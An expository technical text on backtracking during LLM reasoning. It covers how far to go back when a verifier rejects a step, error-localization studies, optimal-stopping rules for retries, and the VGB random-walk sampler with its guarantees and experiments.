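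The same formula can set the width of a beam search from the scores of its current prefixes. If the search holds eight prefixes and the least promising has a 10% chance of success, it needs 44 continuations in all, or six from each prefix after rounding up. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, this rule used 58% as much generation as a search with a fixed eight continuations per prefix, and reached 85.6% accuracy compared with 86.8% for the fixed search.

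## How far to go back and how to sample again

When a trigger rejects a step, the method must choose a return point, the prefix from which the generator starts again. The loop in the previous section always returns to the prefix just before the rejected step. That works if the mistake is in that step, but it is often in an earlier one.

### Why the rejected step may not be the wrong one

Most step verifiers score a step using only what comes before it, so an early mistake that looks plausible can pass. The score may drop only when a later step makes the consequences obvious. Suppose the generator starts the pencil problem by adding instead of multiplying, and writes that the school has 14 + 12 = 26 pencils. It then correctly calculates that the pupils receive 130, and concludes that 26 − 130 = −104 pencils are left. A verifier that missed the first mistake may well reject the last step, because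 a school can't have a negative number of pencils. But resampling only that step won't help, because its subtraction is correct.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, describe this gap with two tests. The incoming test checks whether the problem and the earlier steps support a step. The outgoing test checks whether the step is a valid basis for the next one. An ordinary step-by-step verifier runs only the incoming test. Adding the outgoing test never makes the first flagged step later and sometimes makes it earlier. They also prove that no rule based on incoming verdicts alone can always find this earlier step, since two solutions can have the same incoming verdicts and different outgoing ones. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, but they matter for methods that check each step as soon as the generator writes it. Such methods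 can't run the outgoing test, because the next step doesn't exist yet.

Even an earlier alarm doesn't show where the error began. If two neighbouring steps don't fit together, the error may be in either of them or further back. Wang and colleagues' method, PRO, splits a doubtful pair into finer steps and checks them again. A language model then lists the most likely sources of the error in the whole solution, and PRO compares these candidates, partly by rewriting them. PRO needs a solution that already extends past the error, so it is better suited to repairing a solution afterwards than to checking it during generation.

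Going back too few steps can leave the original error in place, as an example in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper's system, Thought-ICS, has the generator write a complete solution one step at a time. If the answer is judged wrong, the same model identifies the first faulty step, and the system keeps the steps before it and has the generator rewrite the rest. In a physics problem about decaying particles, the generator set up an inequality incorrectly at step 6. The model identified step 10 as the first faulty step, so the system went back to step 9, and the generator reached the same wrong answer. On the next round, the model identified step 6, the system went back to step 5, and the generator solved the problem with a different approach.

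### Choosing a return point

A method can redo the rejected step, return to just before the first step judged wrong, return to the last step with a good score, or start over from the problem statement. The first two options are the same if the verifier scores each step once and the method backtracks at the first low score, but they can differ if the verifier rescores the whole solution, because its judgments of earlier steps may change.

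Going back too little leaves the error in the prefix, while going back too far discards good steps that the generator may get wrong the second time. To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose a trigger rejects step 10 of a 20-step solution. Assume the first error is in step 10 with probability 60%, in step 9 with probability 15%, in step 8 with probability 10%, and somewhere earlier with probability 15%. Assume also that the generator gets each new step right 97% of the time and that a prefix containing an error always leads to a wrong answer.

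| Return to just before | Steps to write | Chance that the kept prefix is sound | Chance of success in one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 (redo the rejected step) | 11 | 60% | 43% |
| Step 9 | 12 | 75% | 52% |
| Step 8 | 13 | 85% | 57% |
| Step 1 (restart) | 20 | 100% | 54% |

Going back two steps further than necessary takes little extra computation and raises the chance of success from 43% to 57%. A restart takes the most computation and does slightly worse than returning to step 8, because the generator must get the first seven steps right again. The third column also gives the highest success rate that retries can reach. However many times the generator redoes step 10, it can't succeed more than 60% of the time, because in the other 40% of cases the error is still in the prefix. This favours going back a short way first, and further if the retries fail, as in the particle problem.

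The best return point also depends on where errors tend to occur. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of 3,872 solutions to questions about audio recordings, solutions average about six steps and first errors cluster around steps 2 and 3, so restarting from the beginning discards little useful work. Restarting a 50-step proof whose first error is at step 40 would discard 39 good steps.

Returning to the first error isn't always right either. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that a generator that can reflect and revise may correct its mistake in a later step, so going back could discard a repaired solution. Comparing the values of the possible return points, minus a penalty for rewriting, would avoid this, but a PRM may not score value accurately. Other methods go back a random distance to depend less on locating the error exactly.

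Samanta and colleagues found that when Thought-ICS returned to a prefix with no error in it, the new solution was right two to four times as often as when the error remained. Part of this gap may come from the problems themselves, since a model is more likely to misjudge where the error is on a problem it understands poorly. The reference error positions came from three stronger language models, not human labels. Each model named the first faulty step, and the researchers took the earliest one when the models disagreed. All three agreed on only 51% of solutions, though they were within one step of each other on 74%.

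### What happens when the error's position is known

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) separates finding a mistake from correcting it, to measure how much a correct return point helps. Its dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, then one of Google's largest language models, to problems from five tasks: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and completing sequences of brackets (Dyck languages). For four of the tasks, at least three people checked each solution and marked the first wrong step, with almost complete agreement. A program did most of the checking for the bracket task.

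The experiment used temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature 0 the model always picks the likeliest next token, and at temperature 1 it samples from its own probabilities. The procedure was as follows:

1. PaLM 2 writes a solution at temperature 0, one step at a time.
2. The method looks up the position of the first error, from the labels or another source. If there is none, it keeps the solution.
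3. Otherwise it keeps the steps before the error, discards the rest, and has PaLM 2 write the faulty step again at temperature 1.
4. If the new step is identical to the old one, PaLM 2 tries again, up to eight times in all.
5. PaLM 2 writes the remaining steps at temperature 0.

The method checks only that the new step is different, not that it's correct, and it goes back only once. As a control, Tyen and colleagues ran the same procedure with error positions chosen at random. The table shows the share of originally wrong answers that became right and the share of originally right answers that became wrong.

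| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers fixed, true position | Wrong answers fixed, random position | Right answers lost, true position | Right answers lost, random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
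| Brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Backtracking to the true position of the error fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% for a random position. The advantage was largest on the bracket task, where solutions are longest and a random guess is least likely to land near the error. Random positions still helped somewhat, because a new sample sometimes succeeds wherever it starts. Even backtracking to the true position turned some right answers into wrong ones, because a solution can contain an error and still reach the right answer, and the rewritten version may not. These loss figures are rough, since each task had only 45 solutions with right answers, except the bracket task, which had 88.

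Whether backtracking helps overall therefore depends on the generator's original accuracy. If the procedure fixes a share G of wrong answers and loses a share L of right ones, it breaks even when the original accuracy is G/(G + L). For the object-tracking task with true positions, that is 0.439/(0.439 + 0.067), or about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that an original accuracy of 50% on this task would rise to 68.6%, while 99% would fall to 92.8%. For the bracket task with random positions, the break-even point is only about 24%.

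They then simulated imperfect error finders. A finder with 70% accuracy, for example, gave the true position 70% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. On most tasks, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers lost once the finder's accuracy reached roughly 60–70%. This is only a rough guide, because even random positions met that condition on three of the five tasks, and the net effect also depends on how accurate the original answers were.

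Real error finders fell short of 60% accuracy. The best model tested, GPT-4, gave exactly the right verdict on 52.9% of solutions when it judged each step separately. Tyen and colleagues also trained a smaller PaLM 2 model to find errors, using four of the tasks for training and the fifth for testing. Its accuracy on the unseen task ranged from 6% for logical deduction to 38% for tracking objects. It beat the larger PaLM 2 model, prompted with three examples, on four of the five tasks.

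GPT-4's results also show how false alarms accumulate when a verifier makes more checks. On the bracket task, GPT-4 recognised 98% of error-free solutions when it judged the whole solution at once, 79% when it judged each step, and 14% when it reasoned in writing about each step. The share of errors it located correctly rose from 7% to 41% and then 44% across the same three methods.

### Finding the first error since 2023

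Those figures are for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Newer models do better, though the tests differ. Researchers usually locate an error with a PRM by taking the first step that scores below 0.5, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) does on ProcessBench. Backtracking with a fixed threshold to the prefix before the rejected step follows the same rule, so a ProcessBench score measures how well that choice of return point would work. The best score in the Qwen team's comparison was 56.5.

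General-purpose models have also improved. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by agents that use tools such as web search. The best of the 20 models they tested labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. One likely reason for the gap is the labelling rule, which marks every later step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects it. A model that notices the error two steps late still gets most of the labels right, but it would backtrack to the wrong step. The 65.8% is within the range that Tyen and colleagues found sufficient in simulation, but their tasks were different. An agent may also have to undo the effects of its actions, which isn't necessary when rewriting a line of mathematics.

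How the generator writes its solution affects how easily a model can find the error. Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics, science and common-sense questions. When the models wrote one step at a time with an end marker, cutting the solution at the position they named left an error-free prefix 60–80% of the time. When they wrote ordinary continuous text and quoted the faulty passage, this fell to 30–45%, because they tended to blame passages that came after the real error. Larger models were more precise, and their choices clustered around the reference position, so they weren't simply going back to the start to avoid the error.

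Thought-ICS improved accuracy by 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning when an outside check reported whether each final answer was right. This overstates what a practical system could gain, because a check that never errs protects every right answer and stops the loop as soon as a retry succeeds, so even aimless resampling would look useful. Part of the gain also came before any correction, since writing one step at a time raised initial accuracy by 6.5 points on average.

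### Going back only when both models fail

The methods in the previous section replace a rejected step with one written by a larger model and then move on, so a poor replacement stays in the solution. In *HeteroReason*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) add backtracking to Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding to handle this case. They reason that if both models write a low-scoring step from the same prefix, the prefix is probably at fault.

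If the large model's rewritten step also scores below the 0.7 threshold, the method searches backward through the last few steps for an anchor, a step the small model wrote and the PRM accepted without a rewrite. The method keeps everything up to the anchor, discards the rest, and has the large model write a new step from there. It can go back at most five times per problem.

The double condition prevents much needless backtracking, because a false alarm on one step triggers it only if the replacement also fails. By skipping rewritten steps, the method goes back to before the stretch where the small model was already struggling. But a wrong step that the PRM scored highly, such as the faulty sum of 535 in the previous section, also qualifies as an anchor, and the method would then keep the error through every retry.

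Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested two setups, both with a 0.5B small model and a 7B PRM. The large model had 7B parameters in one and 1.5B in the other.

| Large model | Method | Gaokao | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Without backtracking | 56.9% | 87.3% | 64.8% | 26.5% | 58.8% |
| 7B | With backtracking | 58.4% | 89.5% | 67.0% | 28.6% | 60.8% |
| 1.5B | Without backtracking | 42.9% | 71.3% | 50.2% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
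| 1.5B | With backtracking | 46.0% | 78.0% | 56.8% | 20.7% | 50.3% |

Backtracking improved accuracy on every benchmark, by an average of 2 points with the stronger model and 5 points with the weaker one. A weaker model more often fails to repair a faulty step, so it gains more from abandoning a bad prefix. Still, the 1.5B model with backtracking remained 8.5 points behind the 7B model without it.

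Backtracking improved accuracy but slowed the method down. On ordinary graphics processors, it ran at 0.68 to 0.93 times the speed of the version without backtracking. Much of the HeteroReason project aims to reduce this slowdown by running the small model on a reprogrammable chip and starting the next step before the PRM has finished scoring the current one. The full system, with these optimisations, kept average accuracy gains of 1.7 and 4.2 points. The experiments don't compare the anchor rule with a simple restart, with redoing the same step, or with using the extra time to generate more whole solutions. They therefore show that this form of backtracking is more accurate than never going back, but not that its choice of return point is a good one.

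### Getting a different step, and what to do when retries run out

Going back achieves nothing if the generator writes the same step again, as it will at temperature 0 apart from small numerical differences in the computation. Tyen and colleagues found that PaLM 2 often repeated the original step even at temperature 1, so they allowed eight tries. They then returned to temperature 0, which confined the extra randomness to the step that needed changing. Samanta and colleagues used temperature 0.5 throughout, so every later step could vary as well.

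Capped retries work well for occasional slips but not for systematic mistakes. If the generator repeats its mistake with probability q on each independent draw, the chance that at least one of eight draws avoids it is 1 − q^8, which is 94% for q = 0.7, 57% for q = 0.9 and 8% for q = 0.99. In the last case, the search has to backtrack further or give the generator new information.

One kind of new information is a note about what failed. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trains a model to issue its own backtrack command and compares ways of continuing afterwards. In reset mode, the program running the model deletes everything after the return point, so the model continues from exactly the same text as the first time. In traced mode, the program also inserts a short note giving the reason for the failure, the first step tried after the return point, and the step that failed. In a grid puzzle,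 the reason might be that a step must fill exactly one empty cell. A model may not be able to use such notes without training, so the training data included artificial notes followed by correct continuations.

The method also needs a rule for what to return when the retries run out. Samanta and colleagues studied this by having each model check its own final answers without outside help. The results differed sharply across the three ways the loop could end.

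| How the loop ended | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepted its current answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The model rejected the answer but found no faulty step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The loop reached its maximum number of rounds | 77.4% | 5.4% |

A solution that keeps failing the check may be correct if the verifier repeatedly flags errors that aren't there, so returning the last attempt is a bad default. When Samanta and colleagues changed the system to return the original solution in the last two cases, the loop went from breaking more answers than it fixed to a small net gain. If step scores are available, the method can keep the best-scoring attempt instead.

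### When another try is worth its cost

A fixed cap sets the same limit on tries for every step, although some steps need one try and others many. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this problem, called Pandora's box, in the 1970s. A person faces closed boxes with unknown rewards, pays to open each one, and may stop at any time and take the best reward found. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies his solution to language models by treating each sample as a box.

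Suppose each try costs c, measured in the same units as the score, and the best score so far is m. A new try with score f improves the best score by f − m if f is higher, and by nothing otherwise. The expected improvement is therefore E[max(0, f − m)], where E denotes the average over the possible scores. Another try is worthwhile as long as this exceeds c. The improvement shrinks as m rises, so there is one value of m at which it exactly equals the cost:

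E[max(0, f − m)] = c

The best policy is to sample until the highest score so far reaches this m. Looking one try ahead is enough to decide whether to stop. The highest score never falls, so if one more try isn't worth the compute now, no later try will be.

If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected improvement is the integral of (f − m) from m to 1, which is (1 − m)²/2. Setting this equal to c gives m = 1 − √(2c), so m is 0.8 when c = 0.02. Each try then passes with probability 0.2, so the method needs five tries on average, and we subtract 0.10 for them. The accepted score is uniform between 0.8 and 1, so it averages 0.9, which leaves a net result of 0.80. The best fixed number of tries is six. The highest of six uniform scores averages 6/7, or about 0.857, and subtracting 0.12 for the six tries leaves about 0.74.

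| Cost per try | Stop when the score reaches | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Capping the number of tries does not change the threshold. If no try passes, the method takes the best one it has seen. With m = 0.8, the chance that none passes is 33% with a cap of five and 17% with a cap of eight.

The net result in the example, 0.80, equals m. This is true in general, so m is also the value of a return point after deductions for retries. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026), which uses the rule to choose among AI models, gives Weitzman's full solution for boxes of different kinds, which is to open boxes in descending order of m and stop when the best reward seen exceeds the highest m among the remaining boxes. Prefixes can be treated as boxes. Suppose redoing the last step gives scores spread uniformly between 0 and 0.6,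 with 0.02 deducted per try, while going back five steps gives scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1, with 0.05 deducted per try. The same calculation gives m ≈ 0.45 for the short return and m ≈ 0.68 for the long one, so the longer return is better even though its deduction per try is 2.5 times as large.

In practice, the distribution of scores isn't known in advance. Kalayci and colleagues estimate it from the samples seen so far, calculate a cautious upper limit for m, and stop once the best score exceeds that limit. In tests on 200 open-ended prompts, with four generators of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two outcome reward models, this rule matched the quality of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer samples. Every sample was a complete response, and Kalayci and colleagues leave using the rule for backtracking to future work.

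They also measured quality with the same reward model that decided when to stop, so the savings don't show that the chosen responses were better. The derivation has the same limit, because it treats f as the true worth of a step. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the rule in the example would still take five tries on average, and the step it accepted would be no better than the first one. The rule has to be tested against correct answers to find out whether it saves anything with a real PRM.

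## Random backtracking that tolerates verifier errors

The rules so far depend on numbers chosen in advance, such as a threshold, a distance to go back and a cap on retries. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, tested a rule of this kind at the level of single tokens. After each new token, the verifier judges the prefix. If the verifier rejects it, the method deletes the last B tokens, fills those positions with the generator's likeliest tokens, and resumes ordinary sampling. It can do this at most Q times per solution.

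In the theoretical part of the paper, the verifier outputs yes or no according to whether any continuation of the prefix can meet the requirement. A perfect verifier can greatly reduce the number of symbols generated. Suppose a generator writes D symbols, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Sampling whole strings takes 2^D attempts on average, or about 21 million symbols for D = 20. Checking each symbol as it appears and redrawing any 1 takes two draws per position on average, or 40 symbols in all.

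In practice, the verifier was a single linear layer applied to the generator's internal activations. In one test, a small model trained on balanced bracket sequences such as [()] was prompted with sequences that had far more square brackets than its training data. On prefixes where it had previously gotten the next symbol wrong, the model completed 33% correctly without backtracking and 92% with up to four backtracks of six tokens each. On 10,000 new prompts of the same kind, up to four backtracks of four tokens cut errors from 462 to 200. When the generator sampled only from its most likely tokens, backtracking cut errors from 240 to 179.

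In the other experiment, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, had to write 800 test cases for a simple Python function. The score was the share of the 800 that were correct and distinct.

| Verifier | Maximum backtracks | Tokens deleted each time | Distinct correct cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 66.0% |
| Random scores | 4 | 4 | 66.3% |
| Trained | 4 | 4 | 71.4% |
| Trained | 10 | 4 | 69.2% |
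| Perfect (a program) | 4 | 4 | 71.9% |

The trained verifier did almost as well as the perfect one, so a better verifier would have added little. Allowing more backtracks didn't help, and Botta and colleagues suspect that needless rewriting gave CodeLlama more chances to make mistakes. The gain over no verifier is 5.4 points, but the standard error of the baseline alone is 4.2 points, so this is only modest evidence that the verifier helps.

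### Sampling from the correct solutions

Even a perfect yes-or-no verifier can change how often each correct solution is produced. Botta and colleagues prove this with strings of 0s and 1s that must contain at least one 0. Seven of the eight strings of length three qualify, so a uniform generator restricted to correct strings should produce each with probability 1/7. A sampler that checks each symbol accepts everything until the prefix is 11, and then has to write a 0. It therefore produces 110 with probability 1/4 and each of the other six strings with probability 1/8. The verifier accepts the prefix 11 because one of its two continuations is correct, even though the other fails.

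*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no answer with the value of a prefix. The method aims to sample from a target distribution, in which a solution's probability is proportional to the generator's probability of writing it times a multiplier. The multiplier can be the reward itself. If the reward is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, the target is the distribution left after sampling many complete solutions and discarding the wrong ones. For graded rewards, the multiplier can be e^(reward/β), where a smaller β favours high rewards more strongly. The value of a prefix is the average multiplier over the generator's continuations, which for right-or-wrong rewards is the chance of success.

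If the values are exact, a method can sample from the target one step at a time, without ever going back. At each prefix it should choose the next step with probability

p(step | prefix) × V(prefix + step) / V(prefix)

where p is the generator's probability and V is the value. Suppose that from some prefix the generator writes step A 80% of the time and step B 20% of the time, and that A leads to a right answer in 10% of cases and B in 60%. Of 100 continuations, 8 succeed through A and 12 through B, so 60% of the correct solutions go through B. The formula gives the same answer, because the prefix has value 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2 and B's probability is 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.6. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole solution cancels every intermediate value and leaves the generator's probability times the reward, divided by the value of the empty prefix. This is exactly the target.

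A sampler can apply the formula by rejection. It draws a step from the generator, keeps it with probability proportional to the step's value, and otherwise draws again. In the three-symbol example, the sampler starts with 1 with probability 3/7, follows it with another 1 with probability 1/3, and then writes the compulsory 0. The string 110 now has the correct probability, 1/7.

Always taking the highest-valued step can miss the best solutions even when the values are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with binary strings of length H. For H = 20, every string that starts with 1 earns a reward of about 0.002. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its second half is all zeros and 0 otherwise, for an average of about 0.001. Beam search ranks prefixes by average reward, so unless it keeps more than 500 of them, it drops every string that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 0.002.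 Step-by-step sampling in proportion to value finds a string with reward 1 in a third of its runs. Beam search does better on other problems.

### How small errors grow with length

In practice, a verifier's values are estimates, and step-by-step sampling can turn small errors in them into large ones. In Rohatgi and colleagues' first example, the generator writes H symbols, each a, b or c with equal probability. A string is correct if it contains no c, so a and b should be equally likely at every position. The verifier's estimates are exact except when the latest symbol is a, when they are too high by a factor of 1 + ε. The sampler then writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 52.4% for ε = 0.1.

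A difference of 2.4 points is small at one position, but it adds up because it is in the same direction at every position. For H = 100, the sampler writes 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, and the normal variation is about 5. For H = 10,000, it writes 5,238 on average instead of 5,000, and the normal variation is only 50. The shift grows in proportion to H and the variation to √H, so the distance from the target grows like ε√H until it reaches its maximum. The table gives approximate distances for ε = 0.1, measured as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

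| Length | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

Every string in this example is still correct, because the verifier gives any prefix containing a c the value 0. However, the mix of correct strings is wrong, which matters if the aim is a varied sample but not if one right answer is enough.

The sampler also loses reward in the second example. Each symbol is 0 or 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and β is set so that the target has a 1 at each position with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. The verifier's estimates are correct but arrive one step late, so its score for a prefix is the true value of that prefix without its last symbol. Both possible next symbols therefore get the same score, and the sampler picks between them at random, writing 1 half of the time instead of 73% at any length. The score after the next symbol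 shows whether the previous one was good, but a sampler that never goes back cannot use that information. A PRM that detects a mistake only from its consequences, as with the negative number of pencils, causes a similar problem.

### The VGB algorithm

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, treats all possible prefixes as a tree. The empty prefix is the root, each prefix's children are its one-step extensions, and its parent is the same prefix without the last step. The method walks around this tree at random:

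1. If a program can check finished solutions, use the true reward as the value of every finished solution.
2. Start at the empty prefix.
3. Give each child of the current prefix a weight equal to the generator's probability of writing that step times the child's estimated value. A finished solution has no children.
4. Give the parent a weight equal to the current prefix's own estimated value. The empty prefix has no parent.
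5. With probability 1/2, stay where you are. Otherwise move to the parent or a child, chosen at random in proportion to the weights.
6. Repeat from line 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the current prefix. If it is unfinished, run the whole walk again.

The walk differs from step-by-step sampling only in its pauses and its chance of moving to the parent. Without the pauses, it would always be at an even length after an even number of rounds, so its distribution would never converge.

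With exact values, the walk is equally likely to go back or forward. The parent's weight is the prefix's own value, which is the average of its children's values, weighted by how often the generator writes each step. This average is also the total weight of the children. In the example with steps A and B, the children's weights of 0.08 and 0.12 add up to 0.2, which is also the parent's weight.

Errors in the estimates upset this balance. Suppose the verifier gives a prefix 0.6 but gives all its children 0.1. The generator's probabilities add up to 1, so the children's weights add up to 0.1, while the parent's weight is 0.6. When the walk moves, it goes back with probability 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. The walk therefore usually backs out of a prefix that later scores suggest the verifier overrated. If all the children scored 0.9 instead, the walk would go back only 40% of the time.

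The chance of backtracking depends on the ratios between scores, not on any single score. On a hard problem, where a prefix and all its children might score 0.01, the walk still moves forward half of the time, while a fixed threshold of 0.7 would reject every step. An error that multiplies all the scores by the same factor therefore has no effect until the last step, which uses the true reward. Errors that change the ratios, such as squaring the scores, still affect the walk.

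In the example with the late scores, the walk can now use the information when it arrives. It goes back in 65% of its moves after writing a 0, but in only 41% after writing a 1. So it undoes bad choices more often than good ones, even though the verifier scores both the same when the generator makes the choice.

### Why intermediate errors cancel

In the long run, the share of rounds the walk spends at a prefix u is proportional to P(u) × Z(u), where P(u) is the generator's probability of writing u and Z(u) is the total weight of the moves available from u. These shares stay constant because the walk moves equally often in both directions between any prefix u and its child w. If w has estimated value v, the walk moves from u to w at a rate proportional to P(u) × Z(u) × p(w | u) × v / Z(u), which equals P(w) × v. It moves from w to u at a rate proportional to P(w) × Z(w) × v / Z(w), which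 is also P(w) × v.

A finished solution has only one move, back to its parent, and the weight of that move is its reward. Its share of the rounds is therefore proportional to the generator's probability of producing it times its reward, which is the target. This holds for any verifier scores on unfinished prefixes, as long as they are positive wherever a correct solution is still possible. Bad intermediate scores change how the walk divides its time among unfinished prefixes and how quickly it explores the tree, but not the mix of finished solutions.

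In 1989, Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum used a walk of this kind to show that if you can roughly count the solutions to certain problems, you can also sample them almost uniformly. VGB extends their walk to generators that prefer some steps to others and to rewards other than right or wrong, using the estimated value in place of the count.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem applies to the walk above if the method knows the true reward of every finished solution and the verifier's score for every unfinished prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For ε = 1, the score may be anywhere from half to twice the true value. Let H be the number of steps in a solution, and let δ be an error tolerance that can be as small as one likes. After on the order of H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ) rounds, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, the walk is at a finished solution with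 probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). The distribution of those finished solutions is within total variation distance δ of the target.

The distance δ doesn't depend on ε, so a verifier that is always wrong by up to a factor of two makes the method slower but its output no less accurate. A walk that goes back and forward equally often needs about H² moves to get H steps from its start. With exact values, the walk also spends only one round in 2H at finished solutions, so the method must run it about H times. The total number of moves is therefore of order H³, or 8,000 for 20 steps and a million for 100 steps, before constant factors. Each move also requires scores for the possible next steps. Making the walk stay longer at finished solutions would cut the total to order H², which Rohatgi and colleagues suspect is the minimum for methods like this one.

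The assumption about the scores is hard to meet because it concerns the ratio between a score and the true value. If a prefix has a true value of 0.001, a score of 0.01 is wrong by a factor of ten, even though the difference is tiny. Labels from eight sampled continuations are too coarse for a verifier to learn such distinctions. On a hard problem, a score that measures correctness rather than value can be off by a factor of hundreds.

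The second theorem relaxes both assumptions. It doesn't need the true reward, and it allows large errors on some prefixes, provided that the average ratio of estimated to true value, and of true to estimated value, is at most 1 + ε at each length. The average is over prefixes of solutions drawn from the target. In this version, the method returns a random prefix from those the walk visited. The guarantee is weaker. Except on solutions that make up a share δ of the target's probability, VGB returns each solution with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its probability under the target. The theorem therefore ensures that good solutions come up, but it doesn't bound how many bad ones come with them.

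If a reliable check exists, best-of-N can pick out the good samples, and the necessary N grows only in proportion to H. But the constants are far too large for practical use. With H = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed probability is 1/38,400 of the target's, and the formula for the number of rounds, H⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴, gives about 2 trillion. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents.

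### Errors that no method can overcome

They also prove that some more natural assumptions are too weak for any efficient method to work. One is that the verifier is accurate on average over the solutions that the generator writes. Training on sampled continuations roughly aims for this, but the generator may rarely visit the prefixes that lead to correct solutions. In their example, the correct solutions all begin with a long run of zeros, which a random generator almost never writes. The verifier's average error is therefore exponentially small even though it is uninformative after that run.

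Small absolute errors aren't enough either. Suppose exactly one string of 40 binary symbols is correct, and the verifier scores every prefix 0 until the string is more than half written. The largest true value it replaces with 0 is 2^−20, so its scores are never off by more than about one in a million. A method that relies on them must still guess the first 20 symbols, which takes on the order of a million attempts.

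One remedy is to add a constant to every score, which prevents a promising prefix from getting a score near zero. If the absolute errors are at most ε times the generator's overall pass rate on the problem, adding that amount makes the second theorem apply, with 2ε in place of ε. This requires an estimate of the pass rate, which a method can get by sampling some complete solutions, unless the problem is so hard that none of them succeeds.

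### The experiments

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small tasks with known rules, using value models trained on the generator's continuations. They did not test it on math benchmarks such as MATH or GSM8K, so the results provide little evidence of how well VGB would work with a PRM on word problems or proofs.

The ABC task is the a, b, c example with strings of 5 to 10 symbols. Both VGB and the step-by-step sampler used the true reward at the last symbol, so both produced only correct strings. The experiment measured how far the distribution of those strings was from uniform. VGB was consistently closer, and its advantage grew with string length. When the value models had plenty of training data, the number of moves VGB made grew roughly with the square of the length, as the theory predicts. With little data, it may grow faster.

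The parity task simulates a verifier that detects errors late. Each string consists of blocks of four or five bits, and the last bit of each block must show whether the sum of the others is even or odd. A string is correct if every block ends in 0. The second-to-last bit of each block determines the last one, but neural networks learn parity slowly, while they learn to detect a final 1 almost at once. A sampler that never backtracks therefore has about an even chance of getting each block wrong, so it succeeds about once in 256 attempts with eight blocks and once in 1,024 with ten. After the early stages of training, VGB found correct strings in less wall-clock time, and its lead grew with the length of the string. This is the clearest speedup in the paper, though the task was designed to produce one.

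The Dyck grammar task uses balanced brackets again, with the code from Botta and colleagues. The generator was a small transformer trained mostly on square brackets, and the researchers gave it a 16-symbol prompt of only round ones. On its own, it completed this prompt correctly 2.8% of the time. The methods in the table used a trained value model instead of true rewards, and each generated 3,000 completions. Block best-of-N samples several candidates for the next stretch of text and keeps the highest-scoring one, while block sampling chooses among them in proportion to their scores. The step counts measure generation effort.

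| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Step-by-step sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Block best-of-N, 8 candidates of 1 symbol | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Block best-of-N, 32 candidates of 8 symbols | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| Block sampling, 32 candidates of 8 symbols | 544 | 69.3% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

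Block best-of-N with eight candidates was the most accurate method, but it kept producing the same few completions. VGB was nearly as accurate and produced more than seven times the variety, but it took 23 times as many steps as step-by-step sampling. If a program could check the finished strings, the step-by-step sampler could be restarted until one passed. At 17 steps per attempt and a 58% success rate, that would take about 29 steps on average. VGB is therefore least useful when a reliable final check exists and any correct answer is acceptable.

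Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which cut the number of steps by four fifths. However, the momentum version matched the target mix of correct completions no better than step-by-step sampling did. Ordinary VGB came closer to the target than step-by-step sampling on all 12 unusual prompts tested, with an average error of 0.25 compared with 0.39. On 10 of the 12, it also used fewer steps than sampling whole strings until one was correct, a method that reproduces the target exactly.

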